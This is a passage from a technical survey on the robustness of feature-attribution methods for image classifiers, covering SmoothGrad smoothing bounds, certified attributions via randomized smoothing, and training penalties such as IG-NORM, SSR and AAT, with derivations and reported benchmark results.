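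These results provide little evidence about attribution attacks. For the comparison with the lower bound, the researchers set r to the median distance between training inputs, so half of all pairs counted as close. Two CIFAR-10 photographs at that distance need not look alike. Every pair also consisted of ordinary data, and the researchers did not search for nearby inputs with very different attributions. For the neural networks, they computed SHAP with a gradient-based approximation, so those experiments did not test the exact Shapley values in the theorem.

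The bounds did not predict which method would be most robust. RISE has the smallest λ in the theorems but was consistently the least astute of the three methods, while CXPlain was the most astute. Scale may be part of the reason, since RISE's scores are average outputs and not differences. The ranking of methods can also depend on the model. In a comparison on four tabular datasets, LIME was more astute than SHAP on all four with a neural network, but on only one with logistic regression.

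Using only the model's outputs does not guarantee stable scores. For tabular data, LIME can first sort each feature's values into bins. Khan and colleagues point out that two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may then receive completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

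## Smoothing, which bounds predictions and attributions together

Low curvature makes saliency maps stable, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every border between linear regions. Averaging the network's output over random noise removes these jumps and limits how quickly both the predictions and the saliency maps can change with the input. These limits hold for any weights, as long as the network's output is bounded.

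### Two bounds from one average

Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)], where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. This is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, the same operation that blurs a photograph. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of f over the same noise, and Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues is that the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average:

E[∇f(x + z)] = ∇f_σ(x).

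SmoothGrad on f is therefore exactly the saliency map of f_σ. To derive this, write q for the Gaussian density, so that f_σ(x) = ∫ f(u) q(u − x) du. Only q depends on x, and differentiating it brings down a factor of (u − x)/σ². Hence

∇f_σ(x) = E[z · f(x + z)] / σ²,

and integration by parts turns the right-hand side into E[∇f(x + z)]. ReLU networks are smooth enough for both steps.

The formula with z contains the values of f but not its slope, so a limit on the values is enough to limit the gradient. Suppose |f| is at most F for every input. Along any direction of length 1, the noise has a mean absolute value of σ√(2/π), so

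‖∇f_σ(x)‖₂ ≤ F√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8F/σ.

This is a Lipschitz constant for the smoothed score. Differentiating again gives the smoothed score's input Hessian:

H_σ(x) = E[(zzᵀ − σ²I) · f(x + z)] / σ⁴.

Along a direction u of length 1, the curvature is E[(s² − 1) · f(x + z)] / σ², where s = u·z/σ is a standard normal variable. Since s² has a mean of 1, the two terms contribute at most F/σ² each. A bound on the curvature is a bound on λ for the saliency map, so

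λ ≤ 2F/σ².

This is Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues. They do not state the gradient bound, but it follows from a lemma in their proof. Their constant is about twice as large as necessary, because the mean of |s² − 1| is only 0.97.

The table gives both bounds for F = 1. The last column is for a two-class model that predicts the positive class when f_σ is above zero.

| σ | Gradient at most | λ at most | Guaranteed label radius at a score of 0.8 |
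|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8 | 0.50 |

Doubling the noise halves the gradient bound and quarters the bound on λ. It can also move the score towards zero, which would offset some of the gain in the label radius.

The bound F has to hold over the whole input space. Probabilities are bounded everywhere, and subtracting 0.5 from a probability doesn't change its gradient, so F = 0.5 is enough for them. The logits of a ReLU network usually grow without limit, so they have no finite F. But if the score is L-Lipschitz, the same derivation with ∇f in place of f gives λ ≤ 0.8L/σ. For example, the saliency map of min(x₁, x₂) has no finite λ, but SmoothGrad with σ = 1 has an exact λ of 0.56, compared with a bound of 0.8.

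### Limits of the bound on λ

Two gradients of length 3.2 or less can differ by at most 6.4, and with λ = 32 the map could change by that much within a distance of 0.2. The bound on λ therefore adds information only for perturbations shorter than about 0.8σ.

It also applies to raw scores, and smoothing shortens the gradient. The saliency map of the earlier two-feature function, 0.5 + 0.001 · (sin(100x₁) + cos(100x₂)), moves from one feature to the other within an input distance of 0.022. Gaussian smoothing multiplies both waves by exp(−100²σ²/2), which is 0.135 for σ = 0.02. This divides the map's length by 7.4 but leaves its direction unchanged at every point, so a heat map rescaled to a fixed length would be exactly as unstable as before.

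The theorem also applies only to the exact average, while software averages a finite number of noisy copies. For a ReLU network with 50 fixed noise vectors, the computed map averages 50 maps that each jump, so it has no finite λ either, although each jump is 50 times smaller.

Wang and colleagues' Proposition 2 also compares SmoothGrad with the ordinary saliency map. Within a ball of radius δ, SmoothGrad has the smaller upper bound on λ if the noise level σ exceeds √(δF/L), which is 0.25 when F = 1, L = 4 and δ = 0.25. But the saliency map's bound comes from Theorem 1 and can be far too high. Inside a linear region, for example, the saliency map has λ = 0, so smoothing can raise λ but not lower it.

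Their 2020 experiments used networks with standard training. Averaged over attack sizes from 2 to 16 pixel levels, the top-k attack on 1,000 ImageNet images produced a cosine distance of about 0.31 for saliency maps, 0.25 for IG and 0.16 for SmoothGrad. On CIFAR-10, where they used less noise, SmoothGrad (0.21) was no better than IG (0.20). They also attacked the saliency maps of 200 ImageNet images and computed the other attributions on the same perturbed images, and IG changed more than SmoothGrad. These results are encouraging for attributions, but the original network still made the predictions, so smoothing did not make the predictions more robust.

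### Which model the map explains

Both bounds apply to the same model only if f_σ also makes the predictions. If f makes them and SmoothGrad provides the attribution map, the map is stable but describes f_σ rather than f.

The smoothed function f_σ can differ greatly from the original f. For f(x) = 0.5 + sin(100x) and σ = 0.25, f_σ is 0.5 everywhere, to more than 100 decimal places. SmoothGrad returns a slope of practically zero at every input, which is correct for f_σ, but f has slopes of up to 100. The predicted labels also differ on a third of the line, where f is negative and f_σ is positive.

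In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) generalized this objection. They argue that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model automatically gives robust explanations. For other models, combining the model with a smoothing kernel makes the explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They proved this trade-off for SmoothGrad and tested it on six explanation methods and four network architectures. The claim about robust models cannot hold if "robust" only means having stable labels, since the saliency map of 0.5 + 0.001 sin(100x) is unstable even though its label is stable. The claim about faithfulness fits the example above.

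Later work describes the same drawback in other terms. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) found that more smoothing makes a map less faithful to the original gradient but more stable when the randomness in training changes. This stability differs from robustness to perturbed inputs. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, attributes the graininess of ReLU saliency maps to the network's reliance on high-frequency information. SmoothGrad removes the high frequencies by creating a surrogate for the network, so its cleaner map leaves out part of the explanation if the network uses this information.

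The most direct reply is to use the smoothed model for predictions too. SmoothGrad is then its exact saliency map and loses no faithfulness. This is close to randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and predicts the class that wins most often. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, restate the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved for it in 2019. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no l_2 perturbation shorter than

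R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the prediction, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With two classes, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The gradient bound gives only 0.25 for the same case, since votes of +1 and −1 then average 0.8.

Randomized smoothing averages votes, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, whereas SmoothGrad averages the gradients of a logit or a probability. SmoothGrad therefore matches the deployed model's gradient exactly only if that model averages the same score that SmoothGrad differentiates. Smoothing also requires many passes through the network for every prediction, and high noise degrades the underlying model's performance.

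Another reply is that SmoothGrad explains f itself. The linear function that best predicts f(x + z) from the noise z, by least squares, has weights E[z · f(x + z)]/σ², which is the formula for SmoothGrad. For Gaussian perturbations, SmoothGrad therefore has the lowest possible infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues define it.

That is a good answer in low dimensions, but for images the noise is far larger than it looks. For a 224 by 224 colour image x with pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly every noisy copy with σ = 0.2 lies at an l_2 distance of about 78 from x, while an l_∞ attack with ε = 8/255 moves the image an l_2 distance of at most 12.2. SmoothGrad thus summarizes how the network behaves on very noisy images, which an ordinary network may never have been trained on, so its output may reveal little about the photograph being explained.

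Wang, Fredrikson and Datta offered a further defence in 2021, arguing that for a smoothed one-layer ReLU network, the saliency map approximates the normal of the nearest decision boundary, with an error proportional to 1/σ. They recommended SmoothGrad for standard models when finding the exact boundary takes too much computation. However, their theorem compares two gradients of the smoothed network, so it does not connect the map to the original network's boundary.

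*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) accepts the trade-off but argues that it should be explicit, because researchers almost never optimize explanations directly for a chosen balance of properties. In SmoothGrad, the balance depends on σ, which Smilkov and colleagues chose by eye.

### Certificates for the most important features

A certificate for an attribution is a guarantee, computed for one input, that no perturbation within a given radius changes the attribution by more than a stated amount. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) developed an early kind that measures the linear region of a ReLU network around the input x, where the saliency map is constant. Most later certificates apply to smoothed attributions.

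Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certified top-k overlap. Their main lemma is that if a score h always lies between 0 and 1 and h_σ is its Gaussian average, then Φ⁻¹(h_σ(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. The two-class label radius follows from this, because Φ⁻¹(p_A) has to fall to zero before the label changes. To compare two features, they allowed for one score to fall while the other rises. Feature i therefore stays at least level with feature j for all perturbations up to length ρ if

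Φ( Φ⁻¹(i's smoothed score) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ j's smoothed score.

For example, with σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, a feature with a smoothed score of 0.90 stays ranked above every feature whose smoothed score is 0.81 or less.

Comparing the feature ranked i with the one ranked 2k − i is enough to certify that at least i of the top k features stay in the top k. If fewer than i stayed, at least one of the original top i would have dropped out. More than k − i features would have entered from outside the top k, so at least one of them originally ranked below 2k − i. That feature would now outrank the one that dropped out, which the inequality rules out.

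This certificate was useless for ordinary SmoothGrad maps scaled to run from 0 to 1. With the usual 50 noisy copies, sampling error alone requires a gap of 0.79 between two scores. With 8,192 copies the required gap falls to about 0.06, but the results were still poor. Levine and colleagues therefore gave the highest-scoring features in each noisy copy a score of 1 and all others 0 before averaging. This sparsified SmoothGrad had useful certificates on ImageNet at ρ = 0.03. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, because it relies on random samples. Sparsifying also discards the size of the scores, so a feature barely in the top group counts as much as the strongest one.

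### Certifying the angle

In *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong aimed for a lower bound on cosine similarity. They averaged the attribution over all points in an l_2 ball of radius r. A perturbation shifts the ball, and the part that the old and new balls share contributes equally to both averages. If no attribution is longer than M, the average changes by at most

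a = M · V_U / V_S,

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume that belongs to only one of the two. From this they concluded that the cosine similarity between the two averages is at least

T = ‖h‖₂ / √(‖h‖₂² + a²),

where h is the smoothed attribution at x.

The bound on a is correct, but the conclusion about the cosine is wrong, because T is the cosine when the change is perpendicular to h, which is not the worst case. Take f(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. With r = 1, the average slope is 0.1 at x = −0.1 and −0.1 at x = 0.1. The attribution reverses, so the cosine is −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45. The correct lower bound is √(1 − a²/‖h‖₂²) when a is smaller than ‖h‖₂, and there is none when a is larger. a is larger whenever T is below 0.71, and all the bounds that Wang and Kong list for MNIST and ImageNet are below 0.71.

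In tests on MNIST with 200,000 attacked images per setting, no attack violated the bounds, but this does not rule out violations that the attack failed to find.

High dimensions cause another difficulty. The ImageNet experiments used radii of up to 3.5 and perturbations of length 0.5 or more. In ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart have almost no volume in common. The radius would have to be about 144 for them to share half their volume.

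The attack experiments on CIFAR-10 do not depend on the theorem. Smoothing raised the rank correlation between the original and attacked IG maps from 0.17 to 0.38 for a standard network, but lowered it by about 0.05 for a network trained with TRADES.

### Certifying single pixels

Anani and colleagues certified each pixel separately, so that the certificate is itself a picture. They compute the attribution for 100 noisy copies of the image and label each pixel 1 if it is in the top K% of a copy and 0 otherwise. If a statistical test shows that one label has a probability above τ, the pixel gets that label. If neither does, the method abstains. The certified radius is

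R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

which is 0.10 for σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. The method works for any attribution because it needs only the finished maps.

By the lemma of Levine and colleagues, a perturbation of length R cannot lower the label's probability from τ to below ½, so the certificate guarantees that the pixel's majority label stays the same. The procedure could still abstain on that pixel when run on the perturbed image, and a single map computed without noise has no guarantee.

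They tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images and five classifiers. For maps computed at the input layer of ResNet-18, the method could certify almost no pixels for saliency maps or IG. It certified the most for RISE, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules. The bound λ ≤ 2F/σ² covers the smoothed saliency map of a probability on the same network, so the average can change slowly even when the pixel rankings are mostly noise.

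A map can have many certified pixels and still be uninformative. At the final layer of ResNet-18, saliency maps were among the most certifiable, but they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues also arranged four images of different classes in a grid and measured how many of the certified top pixels fell on the right image. The saliency maps did no better than chance. To measure faithfulness, the researchers deleted the certified top pixels and recorded the drop in confidence. RISE and LRP had the best balance of certified pixels, correct location and faithfulness.

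The table compares the settings for ImageNet.

| Certificate | Property | l_2 radius | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Overlap of the top 20% of features | 0.03 | 8,192 |
| Wang and Kong | Cosine similarity (proof flawed) | 0.5 to 2 | 100,000, about 15 seconds |
| Anani and colleagues | Majority label of each pixel | 0.10 | 100 |

The same noisy copies could also certify the prediction. If one class wins with a probability above 0.75 at σ = 0.15, the smoothed classifier's label is certified within a radius of 0.10, the same as for the certified pixels. A joint guarantee is therefore possible in practice, but only for very small perturbations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l_∞ attack with ε = 8/255 can be about 120 times as long. Certifying a pixel against that attack would require a σ of about 4, four times the whole range of pixel values, even if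 the pixel had the same label in 99.9% of noisy copies.

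## Loss functions that train for both kinds of robustness

Smoothing works on any trained network, but its joint guarantees cover only very small perturbations. The alternative is to train the network to make both its predictions and its attributions robust. Adversarial training and TRADES leave the attribution out of the loss, but several later objectives add a penalty to make it robust. Some penalize the slope of the loss, some its curvature, and some the change in the attribution. The choice of penalty largely determines which kind of robustness improves. In the formulas below, ℓ(x) is the loss at x for a fixed true label, and γ is the weight of the penalty.

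The simplest penalty acts on the slope at the training point:

ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q.

If γ = ε and the l_q norm is the dual of the attack's norm, this is the first-order form of adversarial training described earlier. It also takes less compute, because each update computes the gradient once and then differentiates it with respect to the weights, whereas adversarial training with 40 PGD steps needs 40 gradients before it can update the weights. For attributions, the penalty has the same weakness as every Lipschitz argument, because it makes the gradient smaller but does not stop its direction from changing.

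### Penalizing the attribution of the loss

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed an objective that contains both adversarial training and the gradient penalty as special cases. It applies IG to the loss, and it takes the training input x as the baseline and a perturbed input x′ as the endpoint. The scores are

aᵢ(x, x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ(x + t(x′ − x))/∂xᵢ dt,

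and they divide the change in the loss among the features. The objective adds the size of this vector at the worst neighbour:

ℓ(x) + γ · max over x′ in the ball of size( a(x, x′) ).

Suppose the size is the plain sum of the scores and γ = 1. The sum equals ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) by completeness, so the two ℓ(x) terms cancel and the objective becomes the maximum of ℓ(x′) over the ball, which is the adversarial training objective. Chen and colleagues concluded that training for robust predictions gives some control over attributions, but warned that this control can be weak because large positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum.

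The l_1 norm prevents this cancellation. It is never smaller than the sum, so with γ = 1

ℓ(x) + max ‖a(x, x′)‖₁ ≥ max ℓ(x′),

and a network that makes the left side small also has a small loss under attack. The gradient penalty comes from the same formula when a single gradient at x replaces the average along the path. The scores are then (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂ℓ(x)/∂xᵢ, and their largest l_1 norm in an l_p ball is ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q.

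The sum and the l_1 norm give the same penalty to first order in ε. They can differ only where the gradient changes noticeably within the ball.

### The one-layer case

Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that the two penalties are equal for a model with one linear layer. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presented this result as an equivalence between training for stable explanations and adversarial training.

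Let the labels be y = ±1 and the loss be ℓ(x) = ψ(z), where z = −y · (w·x) and ψ is differentiable, convex and nondecreasing. The logistic loss has this form, with ψ(z) = ln(1 + e^z). For a perturbed input x′, let δ = x′ − x and t = −y · (w·δ), so the perturbation lowers the margin y · (w·x) by t.

Every partial derivative of the loss is −y · wᵢ multiplied by the same factor, ψ′. Averaging along the path therefore gives

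aᵢ = −y · wᵢδᵢ · (ψ(z + t) − ψ(z)) / t.

(For t = 0, ψ′(z) replaces the ratio.) The ratio is never negative, so the l_1 norm is

‖a‖₁ = ( Σᵢ |wᵢδᵢ| ) · (ψ(z + t) − ψ(z)) / t.

In an l_∞ ball, the sum is at most ε‖w‖₁. The ratio is the slope of a chord of ψ that starts at z, and for a convex function this slope never falls as t grows. The largest possible t is also ε‖w‖₁. The perturbation δᵢ = −y · ε · sign(wᵢ) attains both maxima at once, so

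max ‖a‖₁ = ψ(z + ε‖w‖₁) − ψ(z).

This is also the largest possible increase in the loss, because ψ never decreases and no perturbation can lower the margin by more than ε‖w‖₁. Adding ℓ(x) = ψ(z) gives the adversarial loss, which completes the proof.

For example, take w = (2, −1, 0.1), x = (1, 0, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The margin is 2.1 and ‖w‖₁ is 3.1, so the worst perturbation lowers the margin to 1.79. The logistic loss rises by 0.0389, from 0.1155 to 0.1544.

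| Feature | Weight | x | Worst x′ | IG score of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.0251 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.0013 |

The scores are all positive, so their l_1 norm equals their sum, 0.0389. A perturbation that lowers only the first two features by 0.1 produces scores of 0.0228 and −0.0114. These partly cancel in the sum, but their l_1 norm is 0.0342, still below the maximum.

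The theorem concerns a narrower kind of stability than its name suggests. Chalasani and colleagues wanted to limit the l_1 norm of the difference between the ordinary IG maps for x′ and x, both computed from a fixed baseline b. They replaced this difference with the attribution from x to x′ because the two are intuitively "not too different". In the example they differ considerably. With a baseline of zero and x′ = (0.9, −0.1, 0.9), the ordinary IG map of the loss changes by 0.069 in the l_1 norm, although the loss rises by just 0.013. The largest adversarial rise anywhere in the ball is 0.039, so adversarial training does not minimize the worst change in the ordinary map.

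### Why the proof stops at one layer

The proof works only if all the partial derivatives share one factor. In a deeper network they vary separately along the path, and the neighbour with the highest loss may not be the one with the largest attribution. For instance, a two-layer ReLU network can compute the loss 1 + |x₁| − |x₂|. In the l_∞ ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 0), the loss rises by at most 0.1. At (0.1, 0.1) it doesn't rise at all, yet the attribution scores are (0.1, −0.1), with an l_1 norm of 0.2. Even with a single linear layer, the partial derivatives may not share a factor if the layer feeds a softmax over three or more classes, because the gradient can then change direction.

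In deep networks the l_1 penalty is therefore stricter than adversarial training. But it is still a penalty on the slope. Each score is at most ε times an average partial derivative, so for an l_∞ ball

max |ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ max ‖a(x, x′)‖₁ ≤ ε · L,

where L is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the ball, measured by the l_1 norm of the gradient. A small L makes the penalty small however often the gradient changes direction.

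The earlier function min(x₁, x₂) shows how much this can miss. Suppose it is the loss near x = (1, 1.1), and let x′ = (1.1, 1). The ordinary IG map with baseline (0, 0) jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of 2 in the l_1 norm. The attribution from x to x′ is (0.05, −0.05), with an l_1 norm of only 0.1. This norm shrinks to zero as the two points approach the diagonal from either side, but the jump in the ordinary map stays the same size.

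### What the 2019 training runs achieved

Chen and colleagues tested two versions. IG-NORM is the objective above with the l_1 norm. IG-SUM-NORM combines the norm with the sum, which puts the adversarial loss back in explicitly:

max over x′ in the ball of [ ℓ(x′) + γ · ‖a(x, x′)‖₁ ].

Both methods alternate between an attack and a weight update, like adversarial training, but each evaluation of the penalty requires gradients at points along a path. On MNIST, each training step used 40 attack steps with 10 gradients each, then 50 gradients for the weight update, for a total of 450. Training also has to differentiate each of these gradients again. Adversarial training with 40 attack steps requires 41 gradients and no second derivatives.

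The researchers compared the two versions with standard and adversarial training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a set of flower photographs. They attacked the predictions with PGD and the IG maps with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy under attack, followed by the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed in the top ranks.

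| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% / 47% | 92% / 63% | 81% / 71% | 88% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% / 39% | 73% / 46% | 66% / 59% | 70% / 72% |
| GTSRB | 21% / 54% | 83% / 69% | 75% / 75% | 77% / 74% |
| Flower | 0% / 8% | 42% / 56% | 24% / 65% | 47% / 66% |

Adversarial training alone made attributions more robust on all four datasets. IG-SUM-NORM raised overlap by a further 5 to 26 percentage points, but lowered accuracy under attack by 3 to 6 points on three datasets. On the fourth, Flower, it improved both, but the test set has only 136 images and the gain in accuracy under attack amounts to seven of them. Clean accuracy was at most 5.4 points below that of standard training.

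Chen and colleagues described the attribution robustness of their methods as consistently better than that of adversarial training. In attacks on IG, this holds for overlap but not for Kendall's rank correlation, on which IG-NORM scored slightly lower than adversarial training for Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778). In attacks on saliency maps, IG-SUM-NORM had a lower overlap than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (55% against 58%) but a higher overlap on the other three datasets.

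The IG-NORM objective is an upper bound on the adversarial loss, so making it small enough should protect predictions at least as well as adversarial training does. In practice, IG-NORM had lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training on every dataset. Chen and colleagues reported that the optimization was ineffective. At the end of training on MNIST, the ordinary loss was around 1, but the penalty was still between 10 and 20. They suspected unstable second derivatives or an unsuitable architecture, and found that training became less stable in deeper networks.

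The number of gradients along the path also affected the results, although it only changes how accurately the sum approximates the integral. With 50 gradients per update on MNIST, IG-NORM reached 81% accuracy under attack and 71% overlap. With 100, accuracy under attack rose to 89% and overlap fell to 60%. A closer approximation to the same objective therefore made predictions more robust and attributions less robust. The researchers kept 50 because it gave the best attribution robustness, and they chose the penalty weight by the same criterion. This tuning favours their methods when the robustness of their attributions is compared with that of adversarial training.

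### Penalties on curvature

A curvature penalty could help with both kinds of robustness, even if it was designed for only one. Low curvature makes the saliency map of the loss change less when the input changes slightly, and it limits the second-order part of the increase in loss that an adversarial perturbation can cause.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) designed theirs for predictions, in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*. They compared the loss gradients at two points a short distance h apart:

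ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²,

where z has length 1 and points in the direction of sign(∇ℓ(x)). For small h, the difference is approximately hHz, so the penalty measures curvature without computing the Hessian H. It costs one more gradient per input than the slope penalty and needs no multi-step attack. They reported robustness to adversarial examples on a par with adversarial training.

The penalized difference is exactly the change in the saliency map of the loss between x and one neighbour. This penalty is closer to the definition of attribution robustness than IG-NORM is, although it was designed to make predictions robust. However, it only measures the change in one direction. Suppose the gap between two logits is min(x₁, x₂) and x is (1, 1.1). Lowering x₁ raises the loss fastest, so z points away from the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and the comparison misses the jump in the saliency map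 across it.

Wang and colleagues designed Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) for attributions. It penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian:

ℓ(x) + γ · ξ(x).

The closed form for ReLU networks makes SSR practical to compute. Most of the computation is one backward pass per class, so ten passes for CIFAR-10 but a thousand for the usual ImageNet classes. SSR does not require running an attack during training.

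With two classes, SSR turns out to be a slope penalty too. The earlier formulas give ξ = p(1 − p) · ‖v‖₂² and a loss gradient of length (1 − p) · ‖v‖₂, where p is the probability of the true class and v the difference between the logit gradients. Hence

ξ = ‖∇ℓ‖₂² · p/(1 − p).

SSR is then the squared gradient penalty multiplied by the odds of the true class. A network can reduce the ordinary gradient penalty by becoming more confident, and multiplying by the odds weakens this effect. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and v stays the same, the squared gradient penalty falls by a factor of 2,500, while SSR falls by a factor of about 25.

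SSR should therefore help predictions as well as attributions, although, like the closed form, it misses the borders between linear regions.

### Comparing the maps themselves

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, put the ordinary attribution maps into the loss. Their framework accepts any differentiable attribution g and any smooth measure of dissimilarity D, and it comes in two forms. One leaves the classification loss at the clean input:

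ℓ(x) + γ · max over x′ in the ball of D( g(x′), g(x) ).

The other evaluates both terms at the perturbed input:

max over x′ in the ball of [ ℓ(x′) + γ · D( g(x′), g(x) ) ].

The first form trains for attribution robustness alone, and the second trains for both attribution and prediction robustness. Ivankay and colleagues tested one instance of each, AAT and AdvAAT. In both, g is IG with a black baseline and D is (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two attribution maps. D ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. It is a smooth substitute for rank correlation and top-k overlap, which have no useful gradient.

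Multiplying all the scores by a positive number does not change a correlation, so shrinking the network's gradients does not reduce this penalty. The table applies four penalties to simple functions at (1, 1.1), in an l_∞ ball with ε = 0.1. Each function replaces whatever the penalty acts on, and the baseline for AAT is (0, 0).

| Function | Largest rise | Gradient penalty, γ = ε | IG-NORM | AAT |
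|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100x₁ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The largest rise, the gradient penalty and IG-NORM are the same for x₁ and min(x₁, x₂), although the attribution map of x₁ is stable and that of min(x₁, x₂) jumps. AAT distinguishes these two functions but gives the same value to x₁ and 100x₁, which is a hundred times as steep. A loss needs both kinds of term to penalize both steepness and unstable attribution maps, as AdvAAT does.

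AAT's attack also stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so AAT never trains on an input that changes the network's prediction. AdvAAT's attack does not have this restriction. Like IG-NORM, both methods run an iterative attack that differentiates IG at every step, which adds computation. To get useful second derivatives from ReLU networks, Ivankay and colleagues used the second derivatives of Softplus during the attack but left the attribution maps unchanged.

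The results follow the pattern in the table of functions. Each cell below shows accuracy under a PGD attack, then the top-k overlap of the IG maps under an attribution attack. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial training | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12% / 0.43 | 93% / 0.52 | 0% / 0.76 | 77% / 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11% / 0.43 | 70% / 0.71 | 0% / 0.80 | 41% / 0.81 |
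| CIFAR-10 | 0% / 0.17 | 44% / 0.66 | 0% / 0.86 | 25% / 0.90 |
| GTSRB | 15% / 0.39 | 67% / 0.72 | 27% / 0.75 | 66% / 0.84 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0% / 0.08 | 68% / 0.81 | 0% / 0.91 | 61% / 0.90 |

Networks trained with AAT had more robust attributions than adversarially trained networks on every dataset, but on four of the five they had practically no robustness to adversarial examples. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they were more vulnerable than the standard network. Ivankay and colleagues concluded that robust predictions make attributions more robust, but the reverse is true only to a limited extent.

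AdvAAT kept the robust attributions and recovered much of the accuracy under attack, though that accuracy was below adversarial training's on every dataset, by 1 point on GTSRB and 29 points on Fashion-MNIST. Raising γ on Fashion-MNIST made AdvAAT's attributions more robust and its predictions less robust, and the gains in attribution robustness levelled off once γ exceeded 1. The drop in clean accuracy also varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.9% for the standard network, 80.3% for adversarial training, 73.7% for AAT and 72.2% for AdvAAT. On Restricted ImageNet, AAT was less than a point below the standard network.

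Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks from several random weight initializations and attacked their saliency maps. Two adversarially trained networks had the same accuracy under attack, 93.6%, but their top-k overlaps were 0.40 and 0.11. Adversarial training had made their predictions equally robust, but not their attributions. The overlap also varied across initializations with AAT, but less.

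These figures depend on the strength of the attribution attack. Ivankay and colleagues used 7 attack steps in their evaluation, whereas Chen and colleagues used 50 or 100 and kept the worst of three runs. The attack's Softplus setting also changed the measured overlap considerably, because at extreme values the second derivatives vanish and the attack fails to find good perturbations. Ivankay and colleagues took their IG-SUM-NORM figures from the paper by Chen and colleagues, so the MNIST overlaps of 0.77 for AdvAAT and 0.72 for IG-SUM-NORM don't establish which method is better.

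The best result for both properties together came from an older method that Ivankay and colleagues included for comparison. Singh and colleagues (2019) trained the gradient to resemble the image. At the worst neighbour x′, their penalty is

ln( 1 + exp( cos(∇f₂(x′), x) − cos(∇f₁(x′), x) ) ),

where f₁ is the logit of the true class, f₂ that of its strongest rival, and cos the cosine similarity. It falls as the true class's gradient aligns with the image and the rival's turns away from it. On Restricted ImageNet, it reached 68% accuracy under attack, level with adversarial training, and an overlap of 0.92 against 0.81.

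On MNIST, however, its accuracy under attack was 2.6%. Ivankay and colleagues explained that MNIST images are mostly black, and black pixels have the value zero, so they contribute nothing to the alignment whatever their gradient. Rescaling the pixels to between −1 and 1 hardly helped. A method that depends on how the data encode black is also hard to extend to text or categorical features.

### Weighting pixels and protecting ranks

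The penalties so far treat all features alike, although a viewer mostly notices the strongest ones. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, proposed two penalties that treat strong and weak pixels differently. One of them shapes the map. It applies a softmax to the IG scores of a perturbed image, which turns them into a distribution over pixels, and does this both for the true class and for its strongest rival. With U for the uniform distribution and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty is

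KL(U ‖ P_rival) − KL(U ‖ P_true).

Minimizing it makes the rival class's attribution map more uniform and concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels, as one would expect for a compact object in a photograph.

This can create a clear gap between the important pixels and the rest, which protects their ranks. But the true-class term equals the logarithm of Σ exp(gᵢ), minus the mean score and a constant, so it keeps growing as the network scales up uneven scores. The penalty therefore encourages larger IG scores for the true class. These require a steeper model, whether they add up to a larger change in output, by completeness, or partly cancel each other. The penalty therefore works against the slope penalties unless the rest of the loss limits the scale of the scores.

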